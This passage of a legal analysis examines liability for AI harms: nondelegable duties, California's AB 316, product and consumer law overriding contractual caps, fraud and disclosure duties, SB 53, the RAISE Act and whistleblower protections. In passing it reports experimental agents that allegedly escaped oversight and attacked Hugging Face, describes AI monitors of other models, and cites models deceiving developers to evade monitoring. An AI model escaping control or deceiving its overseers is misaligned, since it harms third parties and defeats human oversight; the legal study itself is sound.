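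**A deployer's content filters** carry out a duty delegated by the developer only if the law already required the developer to filter. The repair app's owner is the developer's customer, not its contractor, so selling it an unfiltered model and telling it to block dangerous answers about gas doesn't by itself delegate a duty. Courts would first have to create a duty for the developer to block those answers. They could avoid this problem by asking whether the developer was itself negligent to rely on a small deployer's filter.

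The doctrine applies more readily to the deployer, especially if it runs a hospital or a school. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published the statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It gives the example of an NHS trust, which runs public hospitals, using a developer's diagnostic tool on patients. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the trust can't escape liability by blaming a defect in the tool, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it undertook to provide.

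This protects the patient, but the developer may pay very little. The trust could seek a share of the damages under a 1978 statute or rely on an indemnity in its purchase contract, as Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises. But the contract may limit or prevent such recovery (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, *New tech, old law part 2*, 2026). If the trust accepted a cap on the developer's liability of 12 months' fees and a court enforced it, the trust could pay almost all of a large award for a tool that the developer built badly.

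**Monitoring by another AI system** is the hardest case to classify. A developer may use one model to monitor another's conversations and block dangerous answers. The monitor is not a legal person, so it cannot be an employee or a contractor, and the taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for it. If an outside vendor built the monitor carelessly, the vendor is a contractor and the testing lab analysis applies.

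But the monitor might miss an obviously dangerous answer even though everyone who built and tested it took reasonable care. Under *Clark*, a California developer would not then have breached a nondelegable duty, because no person was negligent. The taskforce's statement seems to go further. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), someone who owes a nondelegable duty is likely to be liable for harm by an AI even if they weren't negligent in allowing its use. That goes beyond *Woodland* if no contractor was negligent either. The statement isn't binding, and English courts have not yet tested the point.

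Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, also proposes a malfunction doctrine for negligence, similar to the one in product liability law that sometimes lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. This would help the bystander more than a nondelegable duty if the problem is finding anyone who was careless.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a developer cannot avoid these questions by arguing that the model acted on its own. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not assert that it "autonomously caused the harm" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). The rule also covers the repair app's owner.

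Before the bill passed, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) said there were no examples of the defense succeeding and described a failed attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

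The industry groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared the bill would exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text lets defendants raise other defenses and present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and anyone else's fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The exceptions leave the developer in the gas case with several arguments. Although it can't blame the model for choosing to give the wrong answer, it can argue that nobody could have foreseen that answer, which may bring back much of the autonomy argument in another form. It can also blame the lab, since AB 316 doesn't make the developer's duty nondelegable. It can still rely on the subscriber's $180 cap, because a waiver is normally an affirmative defense (a reason to reject a claim even if the allegations are true). The bystander must still prove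 every part of the negligence claim.

### Does the doctrine have a principle?

The legal scholar Glanville Williams complained in 1956 that judges declared duties nondelegable without explaining why. Lord Sumption thought this unfair to the hospital cases, where the reason was the patient's dependence. But he conceded that English law has no "single theory" of nondelegable duties, and that many of the cases about hazardous work rest on "arbitrary distinctions". He also warned against "the exception" "eating up the rule".

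The recent Australian decision doesn't remove the doubt. The five majority judges gave three sets of reasons, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. The judges who wrote jointly insisted that the duty isn't strict liability, because someone must still have failed to take reasonable care, but the firm considers the result "quasi-strict".

Lord Sumption said that the degree of risk alone can't decide whether a duty is nondelegable. This is a serious objection to new nondelegable duties for AI developers, because the most tempting argument for them is that the potential harm is enormous. He left some room for a special policy on work that exposes the public to exceptional danger, which could cover a model capable of helping with a mass-casualty attack. That exception would be a poor basis for making every chatbot developer answer for every contractor.

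Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, examines whether existing legal doctrines such as foreseeability and market share liability can handle AI injuries. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) proposes dividing responsibility among doctors, healthcare organizations and others by treating them as participants in a common enterprise. That could suit accidents in which nobody can tell whose mistake caused the harm, but courts would have to decide who belongs to the enterprise.

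More simply, legislatures can specify a precaution, require the developer to take it, and say that hiring a contractor is no excuse for failing to do so. A California court could then follow *Maloney* without having to compare language models to the reservoirs and swimming lessons in earlier cases.

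## Consumer and product liability law that overrides contract terms

Even if the law stops a developer from blaming its testing lab, the subscriber in the gas heater example may still recover only $180 because of the cap. Consumer and product liability law can remove the cap, to an extent that depends mainly on the country and the kind of loss.

### The United States

In May 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth from a New Jersey dealer as a gift for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, she heard a crack under the hood, the steering wheel spun, and the car hit a brick wall. The fine print on the back of the order form limited the manufacturer's liability to replacing defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles.

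In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce a carmaker's disclaimer of implied warranties, and it let Helen Henningsen sue although only her husband had signed the contract. Nearly every American carmaker used the same form, so buyers couldn't get better terms elsewhere. AI subscribers likewise gain little by switching providers, though the court also relied on how necessary cars had become.

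Every state except Louisiana has adopted the sales article of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute. Section 2-719(3) presumes that a limit on consequential damages is unconscionable if consumer goods have injured someone, but makes no such presumption for commercial losses. If the repair app counts as "goods", its owner would therefore have to justify applying the $180 cap to the subscriber's injuries.

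Sellers can often avoid this rule by disclaiming the warranty itself. If a company validly sells the app "as is", there is no implied warranty to break, so the subscriber has no implied warranty damages for the cap to limit. Some states, including Massachusetts, forbid such disclaimers for consumer goods, but many allow them.

The federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 gives consumers only a little protection against disclaimers. A company that gives consumers a written warranty on a product, or sells them a service contract for it within 90 days of the sale, can't disclaim the implied warranties, though it can sometimes limit how long they last. A company that offers neither avoids the rule, which gives a cautious developer a reason to offer neither. The act also covers only tangible products, so it would probably apply to a household robot but not to a chatbot subscription.

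Tort law gives the subscriber much stronger protection. Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), disclaimers and waivers "do not bar or reduce otherwise valid products-liability claims" for harm to people from new products. A comment leaves open whether well-informed consumers with real bargaining power could give up some protection in exchange for a benefit. A subscriber who clicks "I agree" on a $15 app is very unlikely to qualify. If the app is a product and its defect caused the explosion, the cap shouldn't reduce the subscriber's claim for bodily injury. If the app is a service, the subscriber has to rely on state rules such as California's *Tunkl* factors.

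### The European Union

The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 protects consumers against terms they could not negotiate. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance that disadvantages the consumer. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, starting with those that limit a seller's liability for death or injury. The list is only a guide for judges, but countries can be stricter. Germany bans terms that limit liability for death or injury outright.

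In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the EU's highest court held that national judges can't replace a term that is unfair under this directive with a milder one. A developer that sets a $100 liability cap therefore risks having no cap at all, which gives it a reason to set a fairer cap.

Even without a cap, the subscriber still needs a claim. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on product liability, gives people one without requiring them to prove negligence. It names software as a product, and its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes. It covers products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. (The original text said December 9, but the EU corrected it in May.)

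Under Article 15, a company's liability to the injured person can't be "limited or excluded by a contractual provision or by national law". The 1985 directive that this one replaces had a similar ban, but lawyers disagreed about whether it applied to software.

The new directive covers these losses:

- death and bodily injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work
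- destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally

Lost wages and other financial losses count if they result from a covered harm. The old €500 deductible for property damage also disappears, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). The subscriber could claim for burns, a damaged kitchen and missed work, but not for damage to tools used only in a business.

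The subscriber must still prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused the explosion. This could be very difficult with an AI model, so a judge can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect is likely, the judge must presume the defect unless the company disproves it. The model's developer would share liability with the app's owner if a defect in the model made the app defective. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the app's design, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the model was under its control.

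That last defense could be valuable to AI developers, because they can't test every answer a model might give. But it may not be available everywhere. Finland plans to keep excluding it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

**Open-source software** is exempt only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a small model for free should qualify. Januschewsky doubts that a business offering a free tool on its own website would, and the same doubt applies to a large company that gives away model weights to promote its other products. If the repair app's owner builds an exempt model into a commercial app, the owner can still be liable for the model's defects.

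National legislation is running late. Countries have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into their own law. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts and seven that had taken only early steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8. Januschewsky reports that Austria had published a draft but, as of December 4, its government had not sent a bill to parliament.

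The delay matters because a directive doesn't directly bind private companies. An Austrian subscriber couldn't sue a developer under the directive alone, though Austrian judges would have to interpret existing law consistently with it as far as possible. The subscriber might also have a claim against the Austrian state for missing the deadline.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

Under British law, a business cannot use a contract term or a notice to exclude or limit its liability for death or bodily injury caused by negligence. Since 2015, section 2(1) of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 has applied this ban to contracts between businesses, and section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 has applied it to consumers. Consumers keep this protection even if the parties choose foreign law, provided the contract has a close connection with the UK.

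Both sections apply only to negligence. A British subscriber could recover in full for the injuries if the app's owner never tested its answers about gas. The ban would not help the subscriber if everyone took reasonable care, because it preserves existing liability and does not create any. Limits on liability for property damage and financial loss can be enforceable if they are fair to the consumer.

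The Consumer Protection Act 1987 creates strict liability that no contract can exclude, but it covers "goods", and it's unclear whether software on its own qualifies. Northern Ireland also has to implement the new EU directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so a subscriber in Belfast may soon have better protection than one in London.

Australian consumer law counts computer software as goods and voids terms that exclude its guarantees of quality and care. Valve, the American company behind the game store Steam, told Australian customers they had no right to refunds. It argued that Washington State law governed its contracts, but the Federal Court rejected that argument in 2016 and later fined the company A$3 million. A chatbot that runs entirely on the developer's computers might be a service instead, but services come with a guarantee of due care and skill that contracts can't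 exclude either.

The table applies these rules to the gas heater accident. The entries are for a case in which the app was defective, a developer's or deployer's liability cap would otherwise apply, and the EU country has implemented the new directive. The bystander signed no contract, so the bystander rows show whether the bystander has a claim at all.

| Person and loss | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Australia |
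|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber: bodily injury | Cap fails if the app is a product; otherwise state law decides | Cap fails | Cap fails if there was negligence | Cap fails |
| Subscriber: property damage | Varies by state | Cap fails, except for property used only for work | Cap must be fair | Cap fails |
| Subscriber: financial loss alone | Cap usually holds | Cap must be fair | Cap must be fair | Cap fails if the seller broke a guarantee |
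| Deployer: bodily injury to a sole owner | Cap probably fails if the model is a product | Cap fails | Cap fails if there was negligence | Cap fails if the model counts as goods |
| Deployer: property damage | Cap usually holds | National law decides | Cap must be reasonable | Cap can hold if fair |
| Deployer: financial loss alone | Cap usually holds | National law decides | Cap must be reasonable | Cap can hold if fair |
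| Bystander: bodily injury | Claim for negligence, or strict liability if the app is a product | Strict liability | Claim for negligence | Strict liability if the app counts as goods |
| Bystander: property damage | Same as for injury | Strict liability, except for property used only for work | Claim for negligence | Strict liability for household property if the app counts as goods |
| Bystander: financial loss alone | Usually no claim | National law decides | Usually no claim | Usually no claim |

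### Is a chatbot a product?

Whether an AI system counts as a product may decide whether the contract matters for an injured American subscriber. Judges have traditionally refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, so the publisher wasn't strictly liable. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools, and suggested that software might resemble the charts if it failed to do what it was designed to do. An AI system's wrong answer about a gas heater resembles a wrong encyclopedia entry about a mushroom, but it also comes from software that isn't working properly.

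The most important ruling on chatbots so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long conversations with characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and disowned any contract her son had entered into as a minor. The company argued that its app was a service.

Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the product liability claims. She distinguished the app's design from the ideas expressed in its conversations. Garcia had complained about sexual messages and remarks about suicide, but also about design defects, including the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to block indecent content. Conway held that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from such defects. She cited a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that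 the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver.

McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) contrast the decision with the prevailing view that software isn't a product. The decision is a weak precedent, though. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties settled in January 2026 before any trial. Conway had also declined to certify an early appeal, according to the National Law Review, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

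Later cases haven't settled the matter. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, but the court wouldn't extend product liability to social media, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. Plaintiffs can evidently win even when a platform isn't treated as a product, but a negligence claim over a service is much easier to waive than a product liability claim.

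In May 2026 Google asked a judge to dismiss a suit over the suicide of a man who had used its Gemini chatbot. It argued that the complaints about design were really about the chatbot's output, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). This is a serious objection to Conway's distinction. A language model's design produces its answers, so a lawyer can usually describe the same failure either way. The subscriber's lawyer would say that the app had no safeguard for questions about gas, and the developer's lawyer would reply that only the app's answer was wrong.

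A judge could ask what the developer would have had to change to prevent the injury. If a filter, an age check or further testing would have prevented such injuries across many conversations, the claim concerns design. If the subscriber's only complaint is that one statement was false, the claim resembles the mushroom case. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would avoid the dispute by classifying AI systems as products.

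The EU has settled more of this, but not all. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems and software delivered as an online service as covered. Yet the directive's preamble excludes information as such. In the *Krone* case (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's highest court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that its model's advice about gas is no different. That argument should probably fail, because a newspaper only carries advice that a person wrote, while the model generated this advice itself, and generating advice is its function. No European court appears to have ruled on this yet.

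### Purely financial loss

Suppose the app wrongly tells the subscriber to replace a working heater, and the subscriber wastes $3,000. In the United States, product liability doesn't usually cover a purely financial loss like this, and negligence law rarely does. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents away. The court worried that there was no sensible place to limit liability, since each loss would cause others. Liability for the subscriber's loss would be easier to limit, but the subscriber also has a contract, and judges generally let the contract determine who bears such losses.

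Excluding purely financial loss from strict liability is defensible for advice about heaters, but much harder to defend for AI agents that buy things or move money, because financial loss is the main harm they are likely to cause. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses an AI agent causes. Under the new EU directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand would be strictly liable if the agent injured someone, but not if it only lost their money. An EU consumer could challenge the liability cap as unfair and still have no strict liability claim for the loss.

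A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in claims under national law, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Renewed calls for such rules have since divided the parliament's centrist parties, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

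### Business customers

These laws help the deployer least. If the explosion makes thousands of subscribers cancel, the deployer cannot recover the lost revenue under the EU's product liability directive, which compensates only natural persons. The 1993 directive also doesn't help, because it protects only consumers. An American court would usually enforce the $60,000 cap.

British law gives business customers more protection. A local council in St Albans bought software from ICL to help administer a tax. An error overstated the number of taxpayers, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. ICL's contract capped its liability at £100,000. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the cap was unreasonable, because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance and the council had little choice of supplier. A small deployer could make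 almost the same argument against a major AI developer. The argument would probably fail if California law governed the contract, since the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 protects businesses only weakly against a foreign choice of law.

These systems generally let companies agree among themselves who ultimately pays for an injury. In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), a company rented out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man at the customer's quarry. The English Court of Appeal let the rental company collect an indemnity from the customer. Section 2(1) didn't apply, because the man's widow could still recover in full. The EU's ban also protects only the injured person, and a company that has paid can seek reimbursement from the others under national law.

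Under a special rule in the EU directive, a company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from that firm if the software is defective. The supplier must count as a "small" or "micro" enterprise together with its partner and linked companies, which generally means fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in turnover or assets. The rule could protect a startup that sells a braking program to a carmaker. It would not apply in the gas heater example, where a small firm builds a giant company's model into an app.

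The developer is far too big to use the exception for small suppliers. The directive doesn't prohibit large suppliers from obtaining the same promise, or an indemnity, although a deployer might argue that the exception would be pointless if they could obtain that promise. A two-person app company could therefore agree to reimburse a developer worth more than a trillion dollars. If both companies were liable, the injured subscriber or bystander could still demand the whole sum from the developer.

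## Honest disclosure of known dangerous capabilities

If a deployer proves that the developer was careless, the developer's liability cap will usually still limit what the deployer can recover. The deployer has a much better chance of escaping the cap if it proves that the developer lied.

Suppose a developer's tests show that its newest model can give a novice expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The repair app's owner, who is thinking of switching to that model, asks whether the tests found anything dangerous. The developer could lie and say they didn't. It could tell a half-truth, such as "the model passed nine of our ten safety tests", and leave out what the tenth measured. Or it could say nothing about its tests. The owner learns equally little about the danger each time, but the law punishes lies far more readily than silence.

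### Lies and no-reliance clauses

A contract can hardly ever excuse a deliberate lie about a fact it states. *ABRY Partners V, L.P. v. F&W Acquisition LLC* (Strine, 2006), an opinion from Delaware's business court, is the leading American authority. In 2005 the private equity firm ABRY bought a publisher from another such firm, Providence, for $500 million. Their contract capped ABRY's damages for any false statement in it at $20 million. ABRY later alleged that Providence and the publisher's managers had inflated earnings, partly by adding a week to a British subsidiary's quarter, and that the publisher was worth about $400 million.

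Strine held that the cap couldn't protect Providence if it had lied about a fact in the contract or known that the publisher's statements in it were false. ABRY could then seek to cancel the sale or recover its full losses. If Providence had been only negligent or reckless, the cap would hold. Strine acknowledged that this departs from the Restatement, under which a contract can't excuse recklessness. He thought experienced companies could legitimately bargain over how carefully a seller checks its facts, and he worried that judges and juries would mistake poor judgment for something worse.

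Under Delaware law, an AI developer that calls its model safe in a contract without reading its own test report could keep its $60,000 cap, even though it may have been reckless. It would lose the cap if it had read the report first.

English law has a similar rule. In *HIH Casualty and General Insurance Limited and others v Chase Manhattan Bank* (2003), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, confirmed that a company can't exclude liability for its own fraud in persuading someone to sign a contract. The bank had lent money against the future earnings of films and insured the loans. The insurers said that the brokers who arranged the policy had misled them, and the bank relied on a clause that gave it "no liability of any nature". According to *New HL Case* (Neyers, 2003), three of the five judges thought that a contract might excuse fraud by a company's agents if its words were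 clear enough, which these were not, while Lord Hobhouse thought that no contract could.

A developer that sells through resellers might therefore try to disclaim the resellers' lies. Delaware law might allow this too, because Strine let Providence disclaim lies by the publisher's managers that Providence didn't know about. The same problem can arise inside a developer if a researcher knows the test results and the salesperson who reassures the customer does not. Courts have treated what officers and directors know as the company's own knowledge, but a junior researcher's knowledge may not count, which rewards executives who avoid hearing bad news.

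Developers can weaken a fraud claim more effectively with a no-reliance clause, in which the customer states that it isn't relying on anything said outside the contract. A fraud victim must prove that they relied on the lie, so a customer who signs this clause has already denied part of what it would need to prove. Delaware courts began enforcing such clauses between sophisticated companies in 2001 (Jiang, 2017, *Freedom to Mislead*). Strine defended the practice by arguing that a buyer who signs the clause and then sues over an outside statement must admit to having lied. He also doubted that courts could reliably establish what people had said before signing. But the clause has to be explicit. Standard wording that the document is the parties' whole agreement doesn't defeat a fraud claim.

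This matters because developers make many of their safety claims outside their contracts, in blog posts, sales calls and system cards (published reports on a model's abilities and risks). If the repair app's owner signs a clear no-reliance clause under Delaware law, the owner may be unable to sue for fraud over a false system card. The owner would be safer if the developer repeated the card's safety claims in the contract. A small deployer that accepts standard terms online will rarely be able to negotiate this, though it could argue that Delaware's rule covers only negotiated contracts.

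Strine listed several other courts that give no-reliance clauses little effect, including a federal court in California, where section 1668 also forbids contracts that excuse a party's own fraud. These rules don't help the bystander much, because someone who never heard the developer's false claim can't have relied on it. The bystander has to sue for negligence or a defective product instead.

### When a developer has a duty to speak

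Under general American tort principles, a person who tells a half-truth commits fraud if they know that the missing part makes it misleading. The developer in the example didn't have to mention its ten tests, but once it boasted about nine of them, it had to reveal the problem with the tenth.

Silence is different because, as Strine explained, an omission counts as fraud only if the defendant had a duty to disclose the missing fact. The contract can create that duty. In ABRY, the parties had agreed that any serious setback before closing would matter to the sale. Their agreement therefore arguably required disclosure that a new order system had failed so badly that Amazon stopped buying the publisher's books. A deployer with enough bargaining power could similarly require a developer to report any test in which a model crosses a danger threshold.

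Accident law can also require manufacturers to give reasonable warnings about foreseeable dangers in their products, and a supplier can be negligent if it doesn't disclose a danger it knows of. In California, a supplier can sometimes satisfy this duty by warning a business customer and reasonably relying on it to pass the warning on. Passing the warning on works for an app that gives bad advice about gas valves, but it works badly for biological weapons, because a warning won't deter a criminal who wants the help and the victims can't act on one. The deployer can act on a warning by leaving filters on or restricting who may use the model. A developer that withheld the warning would struggle to blame the deployer for failing to take those precautions.

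Consumer protection law covers more cases, because the government can often sue without proving that any particular person relied on a statement. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the commission can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. In 1984, it found that International Harvester knew hot fuel could spray from its tractors' tanks but did not adequately warn farmers. It ruled that this failure was unfair rather than deceptive. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that hides a serious danger from its users, but only the commission can enforce the Act.

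California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state still has to prove what OpenAI promised and what it knew. A win on the deception claim would penalize misleading assurances, but it wouldn't establish a general duty to publish dangerous test results.

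Publicly traded developers, such as Google's parent company Alphabet, also owe duties to investors. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the securities rule against misleading statements, though a half-truth can. Investors can't sign away their protection under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, but that protection covers only losses on shares, not injuries caused by a model.

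### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two state laws come closest to making developers reveal what their tests find. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments align the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

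Both laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties, and the fines for breaking them, apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those in which a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, unless it only repeats publicly accessible information.

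The table compares the main terms. The New York terms come from the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as written in the Assembly companion to the Senate bill that Hochul signed.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one, follow it and review it yearly | Same, but they must describe their methods "in detail" |
| Report at a model's release | Large developers summarize catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Same |
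| Risks from internal use | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, or on a schedule that the office accepts |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred |
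| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who enforces the disclosure duties | Attorney general | Attorney general; the office can also fine developers $1,000 a day for failing to register |

Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which covers half-truths as well as lies. They excuse statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The ban also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the fines for breaking it don't. For a large developer, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

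Victims can't use either law to sue over a failure to disclose. New York's final text states that it creates no private right to sue, and only the attorney general can seek fines under California's. The New York text also drops an anti-waiver clause from an earlier version. But both laws leave other claims intact. A bystander suing for negligence could cite a developer's published framework as evidence of precautions the developer thought necessary. In New York, the developer could still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

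A developer can't avoid these duties through an agreement with a customer, but a contract with the federal government sometimes overrides them, because SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with such a contract. A federal agency that buys a model could therefore, in principle, demand secrecy that California would otherwise forbid. New York's text has no such exception.

The biggest gap is that dangerous test results generally don't count as critical safety incidents, because an event must usually have caused actual harm to qualify. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A test showing that a model can assist with biological weapons is therefore not an incident, and neither is the theft of the model's weights unless it leads to death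 or injury. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for future policy and argues that California must ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Reports that arrive only after an injury serve that purpose poorly. New York could improve on this without another statute, since its new office may consider additional reporting requirements.

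### Contracts that silence employees and evaluators

Regulators can't punish a developer for lying unless they learn of the lie, and often only the developer's staff could tell them. Employment contracts usually forbid staff to reveal confidential information. OpenAI once went further and asked departing employees to promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice in 2024 after press reports exposed it.

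SB 53 partly overrides such contracts. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The developer also may not retaliate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway. Employees can sue over violations, and a court can make the developer pay their legal fees.

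Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its contents with officers and directors at least every quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. This should make it harder for executives to avoid learning about a dangerous result, and harder to deny in a fraud case that they knew about it.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who discovers a hidden test result may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. The final text of New York's law has no whistleblower rules.

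Outside evaluators have even less protection, because they aren't the developer's employees. If they find something alarming while bound by a confidentiality agreement, they may have to stay silent or risk a lawsuit. Federal law lets individuals reveal trade secrets in confidence to government officials to report a suspected violation of law, but a dangerous capability doesn't necessarily break any law. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it lets the developers write the summary of what the evaluators found.

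In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organizations would become "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the program fell far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Even with full access, an evaluator does little for anyone outside the company if it has no right to report its findings. A better agreement would let evaluators talk freely to regulators and publish their conclusions, and let the developer remove only details that would create a specific security risk or expose a genuine trade secret.

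### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows how much can depend on whom an employee talks to. On October 9, 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

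The researchers dispute this. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni also wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In that letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they describe Korbak as METR's technical point of contact and deny being the source of a press leak. They say that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. More broadly, they complain that their former colleagues can't tell what the rules allow if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal.

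The case quickly became part of the argument over regulation. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) cites it as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

It's unclear from the public evidence who is right. The researchers may have acted in good faith and still broken a rule. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to control information about the attack, since details of how its agents broke into another company's servers could help other attackers. But if the rules changed without warning, the dismissals will discourage useful conversations with evaluators as well as careless ones.

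SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if their account is accurate. METR isn't one of the recipients the law lists, so telling METR about a danger isn't a protected report. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI fired them for warnings they gave their managers. California could protect reports like the one to METR by adding to the list any evaluators the developer has engaged.

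### When tests find biological-weapons assistance

Suppose the developer in the opening example is large, operates in both states, and plans to release its model in March 2027, when both laws will be in force.

Regulators may hear nothing before the release. The test result isn't an incident, so neither the 15-day nor the 72-hour reporting deadline applies. If employees are already using the model, the developer must send both states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that internal use. But the developer could argue that the biological test doesn't belong in those summaries because the main danger comes from outside users.

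**The public** must get a summary of the assessment and its results by the day of release, along with the steps the developer took under its safety framework. If the developer promised in its framework not to launch such a model without certain safeguards, launching without them is a separate violation. A developer that never releases the model doesn't have to publish a report on it.

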